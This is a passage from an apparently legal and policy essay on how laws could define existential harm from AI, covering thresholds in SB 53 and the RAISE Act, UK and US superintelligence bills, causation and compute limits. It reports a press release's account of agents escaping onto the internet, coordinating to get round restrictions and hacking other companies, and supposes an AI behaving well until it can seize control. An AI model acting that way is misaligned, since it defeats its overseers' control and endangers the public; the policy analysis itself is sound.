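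National legislatures have moved faster. Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News* reports that Belgium's ecocide law came into force on 1 September 2026 as part of a new penal code, and that Mauritius made ecocide a crime in April, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Croatia's government sent a bill to parliament in September, and two Argentine Senate committees approved one in June. *Where Ecocide Law Is Happening* also lists a bill in Mexico and a call by Iran, which has never joined the ICC, for an international crime of ecocide. Both sources come from the campaign, so they record its successes more fully than its defeats.

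European institutions have adopted much of the idea of ecocide but largely avoided the name. The EU's directive on environmental crime, which member states had to put into national law by 21 May 2026, mentions "conduct comparable to 'ecocide'" only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the directive. The Council of Europe, a separate organization with more member states, opened a convention for signature in December 2025. According to The Brussels Times, it covers intentional acts that do substantial, extensive and irreversible damage to an ecosystem, a protected habitat, or the air, soil or water. This is closer to Additional Protocol I, which requires damage to be widespread, long-term and severe, than to the panel's compromise.

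A crime of existential harm would probably spread in the same way, through national laws passed years before any amendment in The Hague. Each legislature would then choose its own threshold. Differing thresholds are tolerable for river pollution but matter more for AI, because a model trained in the country with the highest threshold could harm people in all the others.

### Thresholds in numbers

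Word thresholds leave everyone waiting for a court to say what "severe" means. Legislators in California began by mixing the two methods. SB 1047, a bill of 2024, would have required the developers of very expensive AI models to guard against "critical harm". In the version set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), this meant any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
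- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill set a figure for damage but not for "mass casualties", and its last item left judges to decide which other harms were comparably bad.

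The committee was concerned about disasters as large as human extinction. Its analysis opens with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned that loss of control could lead to extinction. The legislators were nevertheless considering a floor of $500 million, which the damage from a single hurricane can exceed, because they wanted developers to act early.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group, whose report led to SB 53, which became law in September 2025. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's model will "materially contribute" to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model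 gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government and information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a fall in share prices is not property damage, so a $50 billion drop in a company's stock value after an AI scandal would not count as a catastrophe in California.

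SB 53 counts only the harm from a "single incident". Suppose a model gives 30 poisoners the same expert help with a nerve agent, and each of them kills two people in a different city. Unless a court treats the 30 attacks as one incident, none comes near the threshold, even though 60 people have died. SB 1047 would have added up related cyberattacks, and the ecocide proposal would add up one person's cumulative acts. SB 53's rule is the easiest to apply, but it is a poor fit for software, which can fail in the same way in many places at once.

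New York now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, though it first set a higher death threshold. The RAISE Act, which its legislature passed in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment was signed on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that the amended Act uses California's definition. This lowered the death threshold to "more than fifty people" in a single incident, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New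 York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

### Five harms and five thresholds

The table applies each threshold to five events. The environmental texts concern damage to nature, so their columns show the result if an AI law borrowed only their threshold wording, read as described above, and applied it to people and property. The first four events involve a frontier model in one of the ways that SB 53 lists. The fifth is the gradual loss of influence, which kills no one and destroys nothing.

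"Long-term" has to describe how long the affected society takes to recover. If it described the harm to the victims, every murder would qualify as long-term harm, because death is permanent.

| Event | ENMOD | Additional Protocol I | Ecocide panel | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 deaths in one chemical attack | Yes, as severe | No | Doubtful: 60 may not be "a large number" | Probably, as "mass casualties" | Yes |
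| $1.2 billion cyberattack on power grids in two countries | Yes, as severe | No, repairs take less than decades | Yes, severe and across a border | Yes | Yes, if the loss is to property |
| Pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | Yes | Doubtful: recovery may not take decades | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slow loss of control with no single incident | Yes, as long-lasting | Doubtful: may not be severe | Doubtful: may not be severe | Doubtful: only as a "comparable" harm | No |

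Only the Protocol's test comes close to separating extinction from the rest, and it does so by accident. The pandemic would kill about 830 million people. The world has lately been adding some 70 million people a year, so the population might recover in about twelve years, which is arguably too soon to count as "decades". A law on existential harm could reasonably exclude such an event because humanity recovers, but it would be absurd for a law on catastrophe to exclude it, so the two laws need different thresholds.

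The "yes" for the cyberattack in the last column is uncertain for two reasons. If $700 million of the $1.2 billion is lost sales and only $500 million is ruined equipment and data, a court may find that the property damage falls below the threshold. And if a criminal gang directs the model at every step, the same attack seems to fall outside the definition, because the model is under human supervision and has not evaded its user's control.

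Slow loss of control is the only event that clearly falls outside the numeric statutes, because it involves no deaths, ruined property or incident to count. Thresholds defined in words work better, since a permanent change in who runs the world is certainly widespread and long-term. It is harder to show that the change is "severe". Voters who still have food, medicine and entertainment, but whose votes no longer change anything, may have lost control of their future without feeling much disruption. To cover them, a drafter would have to say expressly that losing the power to govern is a severe harm in itself.

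### Why the floor might belong far below extinction

Fifty people are about one in 166 million of those alive. Even the threshold of ten million deaths that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports for a global catastrophe is 200,000 times higher than California's, and the accompanying threshold of ten trillion dollars is 10,000 times higher. SB 53's thresholds are far too low to define existential harm, but the legislature was not trying to define it. Its findings describe the need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks", and low thresholds have advantages for that purpose.

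One argument for a low threshold of harm is that small and enormous harms can have the same cause. If a model evades its developer's control and 60 patients die because it shut down a hospital's computers, the deaths are local, but the same failure of control could matter everywhere. Bostrom argued that existential risks leave no opportunity to learn from errors. A low threshold lets regulators learn from the errors that people survive.

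A low floor also makes it harder for a developer to plead uncertainty. Testers might think that releasing a model would create a one in 100 chance of an attack that kills a thousand people, and a one in a million chance of one that kills everybody. If the statute mentioned only extinction, the developer could say that one in a million is not a "material" risk and take no precautions. With the floor at 50 deaths, the risk of the smaller attack would trigger the duty, and precautions such as making the model refuse to help with pathogens would reduce both risks.

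A low threshold of harm is fair only if the burden on developers stays light, and the California bills suggest that legislators see the connection. Between SB 1047 and SB 53, the definition of harm changed less than the duties did. SB 1047 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. SB 53 mostly requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow what they publish. The committee that examined both bills called SB 53 "very light-touch". A threshold of 50 deaths is sensible for requiring paperwork from a company, but far too low for imprisoning people for crimes against the human species, because a court would be branding someone a would-be destroyer of humanity for risking a disaster the size of a coach crash.

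One serious objection to relying on a low floor, even for safety duties, is that a small disaster may not come before a large one. An engineered virus might be released only once. An AI system capable of seizing control would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, because a failed attempt that killed 60 people would get it shut down. In these cases the floor helps only if developers look for the danger in advance, and SB 53 does at least require the largest developers to assess risks.

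The other objection is that a single low threshold groups together very different dangers. A developer could write a thorough plan against chemical attacks and bank thefts, give a paragraph to the permanent loss of human control, and argue that it had addressed "catastrophic risk". The Act allows "multiple-tiered thresholds" for judging a model's capabilities, but leaves the developer to choose them. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but it is not required to review the 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds for harm.

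Legislators could answer the second objection by writing the tiers themselves. The lowest tier could stay where California and New York have put it, with light duties. A higher tier, for risks to millions of people, could require outside testing before release. The highest, for extinction or a permanent loss of control, could carry criminal penalties and allow no defence based on benefits. The figures for the lower tiers would be arbitrary, as all such figures are, but a company could at least tell which side of them it was on. The top tier would have to be defined in words, because no number of deaths marks the point beyond which humanity cannot recover.

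Slow loss of control fits none of the numeric tiers. A legislature could instead set a threshold for failed attempts to take public services back from AI systems. Three in a year might be enough to order an inquiry.

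## Which conduct and which AI systems the law should cover

A law that names a harm and sets a threshold still has to forbid or require particular acts. It also has to describe the AI systems it covers, so that an engineer can tell before starting a project whether it is legal.

### Result, capability and precursor

Explosives law intervenes at three points. Someone who kills with a bomb commits murder, and the prosecutor must prove the death and trace it to the bomber. Someone who builds a bomb without a lawful reason commits an offence even if it never goes off, because of what the bomb can do. In Britain, a member of the public needs a licence to buy hydrogen peroxide at concentrations above 12%, because bomb makers use it. An AI law can likewise forbid causing the harm (a result), forbid building a system able to cause it (a capability), or restrict the things that lead to such a system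 (a precursor).

A law based on results would apply too late to prevent extinction, which is the problem with making omnicide a crime. A law based on capability can apply in time, if someone can establish what a system is able to do before it does it. Precursors are the easiest to detect, but most people who handle them neither intend harm nor would ever cause it.

California's SB 53 mixes two of these methods. It defines the danger by its results, such as more than 50 deaths, but its duties apply while those results are still only a risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has proposed a federal bill that would apply only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage "are on the line", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Three rival bills in Congress rely more on capability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would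 create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. That leaves the regulator to define much of what counts as dangerous. A criminal ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) needs the definition in the statute itself. Lawmakers in London and Washington each proposed one in September 2026.

### The British bill

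Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026. The campaign group ControlAI had drafted it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Backbench MPs can introduce a bill by its title and supply the full text later, so the details may differ from the draft.

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that can "cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities as they do their jobs. The authorities are the armed forces, the UK government, the intelligence services and the police. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a law firm's news report, quotes a nearly identical definition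 from Sobel's bill.

This definition does not depend on a system's intelligence. A system of modest general ability would qualify if it could shut down the army's communications and keep them down, while a program that beats every human at chess and mathematics is legal. Judges could rely on testimony from defence officials and the results of simulated attacks, evidence they know how to weigh, without having to decide whether a machine thinks better than a person.

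The list of authorities leaves out Parliament, the courts and the governments in Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast. A system that could help a terrorist design a plague, but could not outwit the police, would fall outside the definition, because the danger would not come from power over the authorities. The draft deals with that ability separately, as a precursor.

In another respect the definition is too broad, because it doesn't require the system to act on its own. An "AI system" is anything that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers have not fully specified. If an arms company built a swarm of drones that learned in flight and could destroy several British brigades, the swarm would arguably count as superintelligence because it could neutralise the armed forces, even if it obeyed every order. The Ministry of Defence could not safely buy it, since the ban would bind the Crown. An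 earlier amendment of Sobel's would have avoided this result. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes that amendment's definition as covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", so a system had to be able to do all three by itself.

The draft then restricts three kinds of precursor: resources, skills and accelerants.

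A precursor resource is a measurable input that is essential for building superintelligence. The home secretary would have to list compute, meaning the capacity of chips designed mainly to speed up AI work, and could add other inputs. The draft does not ban or cap compute, but suppliers that the home secretary designates would keep a register of who gets how much and for what purpose. Any supplier that suspected a crime under the Act would have to report it, much as banks report suspected money laundering.

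Precursor skills are abilities of the AI system itself. The draft names four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- acquiring money or credit on a scale that would buy staff, services or infrastructure
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill "independently". It can still do so when human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or when people only carry out its instructions. For example, someone who rents a server because the AI told them to is not in control.

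The draft lets a model have these skills but restricts improving them. Developers would have to take precautions against "material" improvement, such as filtering their training data. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase in the skill. The draft sets no minimum level, so improving a skill from feeble to mediocre can count. It also treats any work designed to produce a material improvement as helping to develop superintelligence, its most serious offence. An engineer who trains a bank's trading software to manage larger sums without human approval is improving its ability to control financial assets independently, and could face the same charge as someone building a machine to overthrow the state. The draft also covers reckless conduct, and it bars people charged with intentional development from citing the benefits of their work as a defence.

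An accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft requires the home secretary to list automated AI research and development as an accelerant, and makes intentionally pursuing it a crime. The crime applies only if AI systems work with "material autonomy", meaning that they set or influence the goals, designs or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved these before each material stage. A company could therefore let AI systems write all the code and run all the experiments, as long as somebody approved each stage beforehand.

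This boundary's main virtue is clarity, but it is easy to satisfy without achieving anything. For example, an engineer can approve a 400-page research plan in a minute. The draft excludes perfunctory involvement when it defines precursor skills, but that exclusion does not apply to accelerants. Extending it to them would take one line.

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking for support for the bill. The government declined, saying the bill was not the right approach. It left open narrower measures against national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The government had doubts about the concept before the bill. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial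 Intelligence* (2025), a minister told the House of Lords that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about superintelligence, though ministers had to take the possibility seriously. Private members' bills rarely become law without government support, as Pinsent Masons notes, so this one will probably matter mostly as a model for other drafters.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). Its definition of superintelligence has two parts, and the bill would ban any system that meets either one.

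The sponsors changed both parts of the bill's definition between its announcement and its introduction. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, first described a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The definition also included a system able to plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", for instance by overthrowing or undermining the US government. When the bill was introduced, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, or one that could plan and execute "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) adds that the system must outperform people in most domains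 or tasks.

The change from "match" to "exceed" gives a company like OpenAI a better defence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can do roughly what people can do. Under "match", a prosecutor could have quoted that remark as an admission that Astra matched human performance. But "exceed" is still hard to apply, because the reported wording doesn't specify whether the human in the comparison is an average adult or the best specialist in each field, or who decides which tasks count. Today's models are better than most adults at organic chemistry but worse than the average adult at unblocking a sink, so the result depends on which tasks are chosen.

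The cognitive half of the definition does not depend on danger, so it would ban even a perfectly obedient system if it were better than us at nearly everything. The sponsors can defend this by arguing that nobody knows how to verify perfect obedience. Sobel made much the same argument when he told MPs that no company, government or individual knew how to keep such a system under control. But the law would then be defining a precursor to existential harm as the harm itself.

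The half about humanity comes closer to existential harm, and adding "destruction" improved it, because although extinction is arguably the most complete form of disempowerment, a court should not have to infer that. "Disempowerment" on its own is hard to prove. The British draft requires a threat to one country's authorities, which officials can test with exercises. The American bill requires a system that could defeat humanity, including every government and army on earth, and no exercise could show that. The sponsors' first summary gave the example of overthrowing the US government, which was easier to test. "Undermining" the government was not easier to test, because a network of automated accounts that spreads lies about an election does that without coming anywhere near disempowering humanity.

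The system must also be able to "plan and execute" the destruction. An AI model that designs a lethal virus but leaves a human terrorist to make and release it can only do the planning, so it would have to come under the bill's precursor rules.

Those rules are much stricter than the British ones. Reason, an American libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill lists six precursor characteristics, traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. According to Stan, the bill's summary also mentions a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign. When the sponsors announced the bill, they named subverting shutdown commands as a dangerous ability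 that it would ban.

The British draft would let a company keep using a model that can hack but would restrict making it better at hacking, while the American bill would ban the model.

### Do today's models already qualify?

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw the leading AI models now in use. The main evidence is the sponsors' press release introducing the bill, which described today's models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the list of six. Schlangen also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. Schlangen writes that people might disagree about whether a doubling means that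 AI "greatly" accelerates research, but that the word "automate" has no such qualifier.

The objection is strong. A defence lawyer could reply that automating "the process" of AI research means automating all of it, from the first idea to the finished model, and that current models automate only parts. A judge who read a criminal statute narrowly might agree. But the gap between partial and full automation is shrinking, and engineers would not want to rely on it as a defence. *AI is now building its own successor* (Barrett, 2026) reports on two disclosures from a single week in September in which leading companies described AI as increasingly building its next version.

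The ban on possession makes the problem worse. If current models qualify, then a hospital that runs one on its own computers possesses a banned system, and so does a student who has downloaded one. An investor in an AI company is funding one. Few of these people have any part in creating a danger to humanity, and a prosecutor who charged only some of them would have no basis in the statute for choosing.

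Schlangen also objects that the bill appears to ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. This objection is weaker, because laws against owning bombs do the same, and a law meant to prevent extinction has to apply before the harm occurs.

Sanders and Casar openly want to restrict current AI development, and their bill would also pause it. They think recent events justify acting now. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sanders's office, describes a July incident at OpenAI in which more than 1,000 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release adds that Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their systems had escaped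 control and hacked into other companies. It quotes promises by all three companies to pause or halt development if their technology outran their safeguards, and presents the bill as a way to hold them to those promises.

The two-week delay is the best argument for restricting precursors. A law that applies only once a system can take control depends on somebody noticing the day it gains that ability, and in July a leading company took days to notice what its own agents were already doing. The same evidence does not justify the current list, though. The July agents were dangerous because they had internet access that nobody had meant to give them. Possessing a similar model on a computer with no network connection is a much smaller risk, but the bill treats the two alike.

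The sponsors' summary would soften the rule by having the new federal agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might keep a model after removing its ability to hack. Removing the ability to do AI research would be harder, because much of that research consists of programming and statistics, and customers pay for both.

Other lawmakers would monitor this precursor without banning it. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, describes a bill that Whitesides, a Democrat, and Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced to track how good the most advanced systems are becoming at AI research on their own. Casar has talked of a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems. Schlangen points out that the September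 bill mentions this term only once and never defines it. The British definition of material autonomy could supply the missing definition if its drafters closed the loophole for perfunctory approvals.

Another solution is to treat existing models differently from future ones. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe applications. A statute could similarly set a date and require a permit for any later model that scored higher on a named test of autonomous AI research than the best model available on that date. This rule would not affect the hospital or the student.

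### Who caused it?

Laws on capability and precursors avoid the hardest questions of causation, because a prosecutor need not link anyone to a death. Those questions return when several people contribute to the dangerous system or when someone else misuses it.

Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a man had died after taking heroin along with several other drugs, and the experts could not say that he would have lived without the heroin. The statute required that death "results" from the drug, and the Supreme Court held that the dealer had not caused the death in that sense. It added that Congress could have written "contributes to" if it had wanted a looser test. California's SB 53 uses such a test in addressing the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to mass death or damage.

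English courts have long accepted material contribution in injury claims. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steel worker had breathed in silica dust from two sources, and his employer was at fault for only one. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had contributed more than a negligible amount to his disease. An AI model that supplies one of several essential steps in making a nerve agent would easily meet that standard, but a model that only corrected the spelling in someone's notes on making it would not.

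"Materially" does less well when many developers each add a little. Suppose that ten companies release similar models, and that each release independently adds a chance of one in 1,000 that someone will cause a catastrophe. The combined chance is

1 − (0.999)^10 ≈ 0.00996

or about 1%. A legislature would probably want to prevent a 1% chance of catastrophe. But each company can say that its own 0.1% is not material, and that the other nine would have created nearly all of the danger without it. The more companies there are, the better this argument works for each of them.

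SB 53's exemption for publicly available information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. A developer therefore can't excuse its model's advice on nerve agents by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same advice. A drafter could extend this to every kind of risk by requiring each developer to assess its model as if no comparable model existed. This rule would overstate how much risk each company adds, but it would treat all companies equally, and nobody would have to work out each one's share of the risk.

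Under ControlAI's draft, an individual who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, counts as having committed it too. Accused people have a defence only if they show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Suppose a professor publishes a more efficient way to train models, and a company later uses it in an illegal project. The professor did not intend to help and could not have known about the company, but it is unclear what "all reasonable steps" would be for someone who publishes a paper. A safer rule would limit liability to people who contributed to a particular project and had reason to suspect what it was.

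Developers who release open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone can then copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copies back. As first summarised, the American bill would have covered systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. That makes the original developer responsible for easy changes, which is fair because the developer could have tested for them before publishing. Whoever makes the hard changes should be responsible for those. A federal discussion draft described by the Office of Rep. Obernolte defines both "material modification" and "substantial modification", and definitions like these would help a court decide when a modified model becomes someone else's responsibility. The drafter would still have to define "easily", perhaps by naming a budget. For example,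 if a tester with $10,000 and a month can make a published model competent at hacking, its publisher should be responsible for the hacking.

Misuse by a third party is difficult to cover because criminal courts tend to treat another adult's free and informed choice as breaking the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin was not guilty of manslaughter when another adult injected himself with it and died. By the same reasoning, an AI company would not have killed the victims of a terrorist who used its model, so a crime defined by its results would rarely apply to the company. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring the largest developers to plan for the risk that their models will give terrorists expert help. The terrorist's free choice is part of that risk, and a developer's liability does not depend on its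 having killed anyone.

This is a good reason to cover misuse with a safety duty and keep the criminal offence for people who build or release a system knowing what it can do. Duties to guard against other people's crimes are common. Pharmacists, for example, have to lock up morphine, but they aren't generally blamed for addiction.

### Compute limits

All of these definitions require somebody to judge what a system can do, and developers do not know that for certain until they have built it. Compute limits avoid this problem by counting the arithmetic operations used in training. The American bill would immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set clear rules. SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes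 legislation, another Senate bill, S. 2938, would also apply to them unless the Energy Secretary proposed a different definition and Congress approved it.

The great advantage of a number is that a company can calculate it in advance:

operations = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, performs 10^19 operations a second. It reaches 10^25 operations in about twelve days and 10^26 in nearly four months. An inspector can check the total against purchase records and electricity bills without understanding the model, and no expert has to testify about whether the system is cleverer than a person. If the law sets the limit at 10^25, a company that stops on day eleven knows it has complied.

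A model trained under a compute limit may still be dangerous, because the danger depends on what the model can do, and training compute is only one of the things that determine that. Better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If they cut it to a third each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations now will need only 10^25 in a little over two years, and a limit that nobody changes will be ten times too high. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which takes far fewer operations than training the large one. And a limit on training compute doesn't account for how many copies of a model run at once. More than 1,000 agents worked together in the July incident at OpenAI, and the compute used to train them would have been the same if there had been only one.

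A limit can also be too strict. If the American pause depends on compute alone, it would stop a very large model that only forecasts the weather.

For these reasons, a compute limit is a poor way to define a crime against humanity's future but a good way to decide whom to inspect. The European Union's AI Act uses a limit roughly in the second way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, but the developer may argue that the model is not dangerous, and regulators may designate smaller models that are. ControlAI's draft is even more cautious. It sets no numerical limit and only requires large suppliers of compute to record where it goes.

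An existential harm statute could combine the methods in sequence. A developer whose training run exceeded the limit would have to test the model for a short list of abilities, such as carrying out AI research without human direction or resisting shutdown, and the results would decide whether the developer needed a permit to continue. Since models below the limit can be dangerous too, a developer of any size who saw those abilities in a model would have to report them. Exceeding the limit would be a serious crime only if the developer also skipped the tests, and prosecutors could prove that offence without showing how the model might cause an existential catastrophe.

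## Intent, and the lesson of genocide law

A developer who skips a compulsory test breaks the law whatever their intent, but genocide requires an intent to destroy a group of people. If two soldiers shoot the same prisoners and only one has that intent, only that one commits genocide. The proposed crime of omnicide would also depend on the killer's intent, so its drafters need to know how courts have handled this requirement.

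### Two intentions in one crime

To prove genocide, a prosecutor must show that the accused meant to commit one of the acts listed in the Genocide Convention, such as killing, much as in a murder trial. The prosecutor must also show that the accused meant the act to help destroy a protected group, in whole or in part. Lawyers call this further aim specific intent. Green stresses in *Genocide, in all the circumstances* that both the act and the aim are required.

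In English law, a trespasser who enters a building to steal is a burglar even if they leave with nothing, while one who enters only to get out of the rain is not. Genocide likewise depends on intent, and the group doesn't have to be destroyed. Someone who kills one person as a step towards wiping out their people can be guilty even if they are arrested the same day. This is the most attractive feature of genocide law as a model for existential harm, because a law built on it could apply after the first death, without waiting for the existential harm itself.

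### Why the drafters insisted on it

In its commentary on the 1947 draft of the Genocide Convention, the UN Secretariat warned that unless states kept strictly to the definition, the idea of genocide might expand indefinitely, into the law of war and the protection of minorities. It accepted that wars and mass displacements could destroy a group, but did not want to call them genocide unless someone aimed to destroy the group.

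In 1948 the Soviet Union proposed replacing the word "intent" with a reference to acts "aimed at" a group's physical destruction. France's delegate saw an advantage in this, because defendants might otherwise plead that they had no such intent. Most delegates preferred to keep the word. Some of their governments had bombed whole cities a few years earlier, and New Zealand's delegate worried that bombing in a total war might be called genocide.

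The French concern proved justified. When critics accused Brazil of genocide against its indigenous peoples in the 1960s, its government replied that the killers had only wanted land. In 1974, Paraguay's defence minister answered a similar charge by saying that there were victims and perpetrators but no intent.

In its answer, Brazil confused intent with motive. Intent is what a person is trying to bring about, and motive is why. A nephew who poisons his aunt for her house intends her death, even if he would have been just as happy to inherit the house another way. Settlers who kill an entire people for its land likewise intend to destroy that people.

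Lawyers still argue over the distinction between intent and motive. Myanmar told the International Court of Justice (ICJ) that it had attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, to fight terrorism. Philippe Sands replied for The Gambia that this was merely an assertion about motive, as The New York Times' *Myanmar* (2026) reports.

### How judges infer an aim that nobody admits

Governments rarely announce that they intend to commit genocide, so courts have to work out intent from what people did. The tribunal for Rwanda set out how to do this in 1998, when it convicted Jean-Paul Akayesu, the mayor of a rural district. The judges said that without a confession they could infer intent from the circumstances, such as other crimes against the same group, the scale and brutality of the killings, and whether the killers picked out members of one group while sparing everyone else. Akayesu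 had also made speeches that his listeners took as a call to kill Tutsis. One sentence of the judgment suggested a looser rule, under which an offender was guilty if he "knew or should have known" that his act would destroy the group, but later courts did not build on it.

Goran Jelisić killed prisoners at a camp in Brčko, Bosnia, where he called himself the "Serb Adolf", and he pleaded guilty to 13 murders. The trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted him of genocide because he seemed to kill at random and sometimes let prisoners go. In 2001 the appeals judges held that genocide requires the perpetrator to seek the group's destruction, but that a reasonable court could have found this aim in Jelisić despite his erratic behaviour. They still declined to order a new trial.

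The case of Radislav Krstić, a Bosnian Serb general, shows how the law distinguishes intending genocide from knowing that others intend it. His corps supplied men and equipment for the killing of more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica in 1995. The trial judges convicted him of genocide and sentenced him to 46 years. In 2004 the appeals judges agreed that genocide had taken place, but concluded that Krstić had only known what his superiors intended and had let them use his troops. They held that knowledge alone could not prove that he shared the aim, so they convicted him of aiding and abetting genocide instead and cut the sentence to 35 years. In a passage of the judgment quoted in Deen-Racsmány's *The Gambia v. Myanmar and the Nature of Genocidal “Intent to Destroy”* (2026), they described specific intent as a guard against the danger "that convictions for this crime will be imposed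 lightly".

### The only reasonable inference

The ICJ cannot send anyone to prison, but its approach is equally strict. In *Bosnia v. Serbia* (2007), it said that a pattern of conduct would prove genocidal intent only if it could point to nothing else. In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), it restated the test, requiring genocidal intent to be the only inference that could reasonably be drawn from the conduct.

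Suppose an army burns 50 villages and shoots some of the inhabitants. The army may have wanted to destroy the group, to drive it across the border or to defeat guerrillas hiding among it. If driving people out remains a reasonable explanation of everything the army did, the claim of genocide fails, even if destruction is the more likely explanation. A state can also lose if the other side convincingly proves a general plan, but Martin (2026) notes in *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* that Bosnia met the standard only for Srebrenica and Croatia did not meet it at all. An article in Opinio Juris (May 2026) argued that the Court's rules were designed to make findings of genocide "institutionally rare".

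At the end of a trial, a court can infer genocidal intent only if it is the only reasonable conclusion from the evidence. In 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court applied this test before trial and refused to include genocide in an arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. The appeals judges ruled the next year that the test was too strict for that stage, and a second warrant included genocide.

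### The Gambia v. Myanmar

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The court had judged only two genocide cases before and had never found that a state had committed the crime, according to Amos's *The Court Finally Said the Word* (2026). The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), devotes 96 of its 646 paragraphs to genocidal intent.

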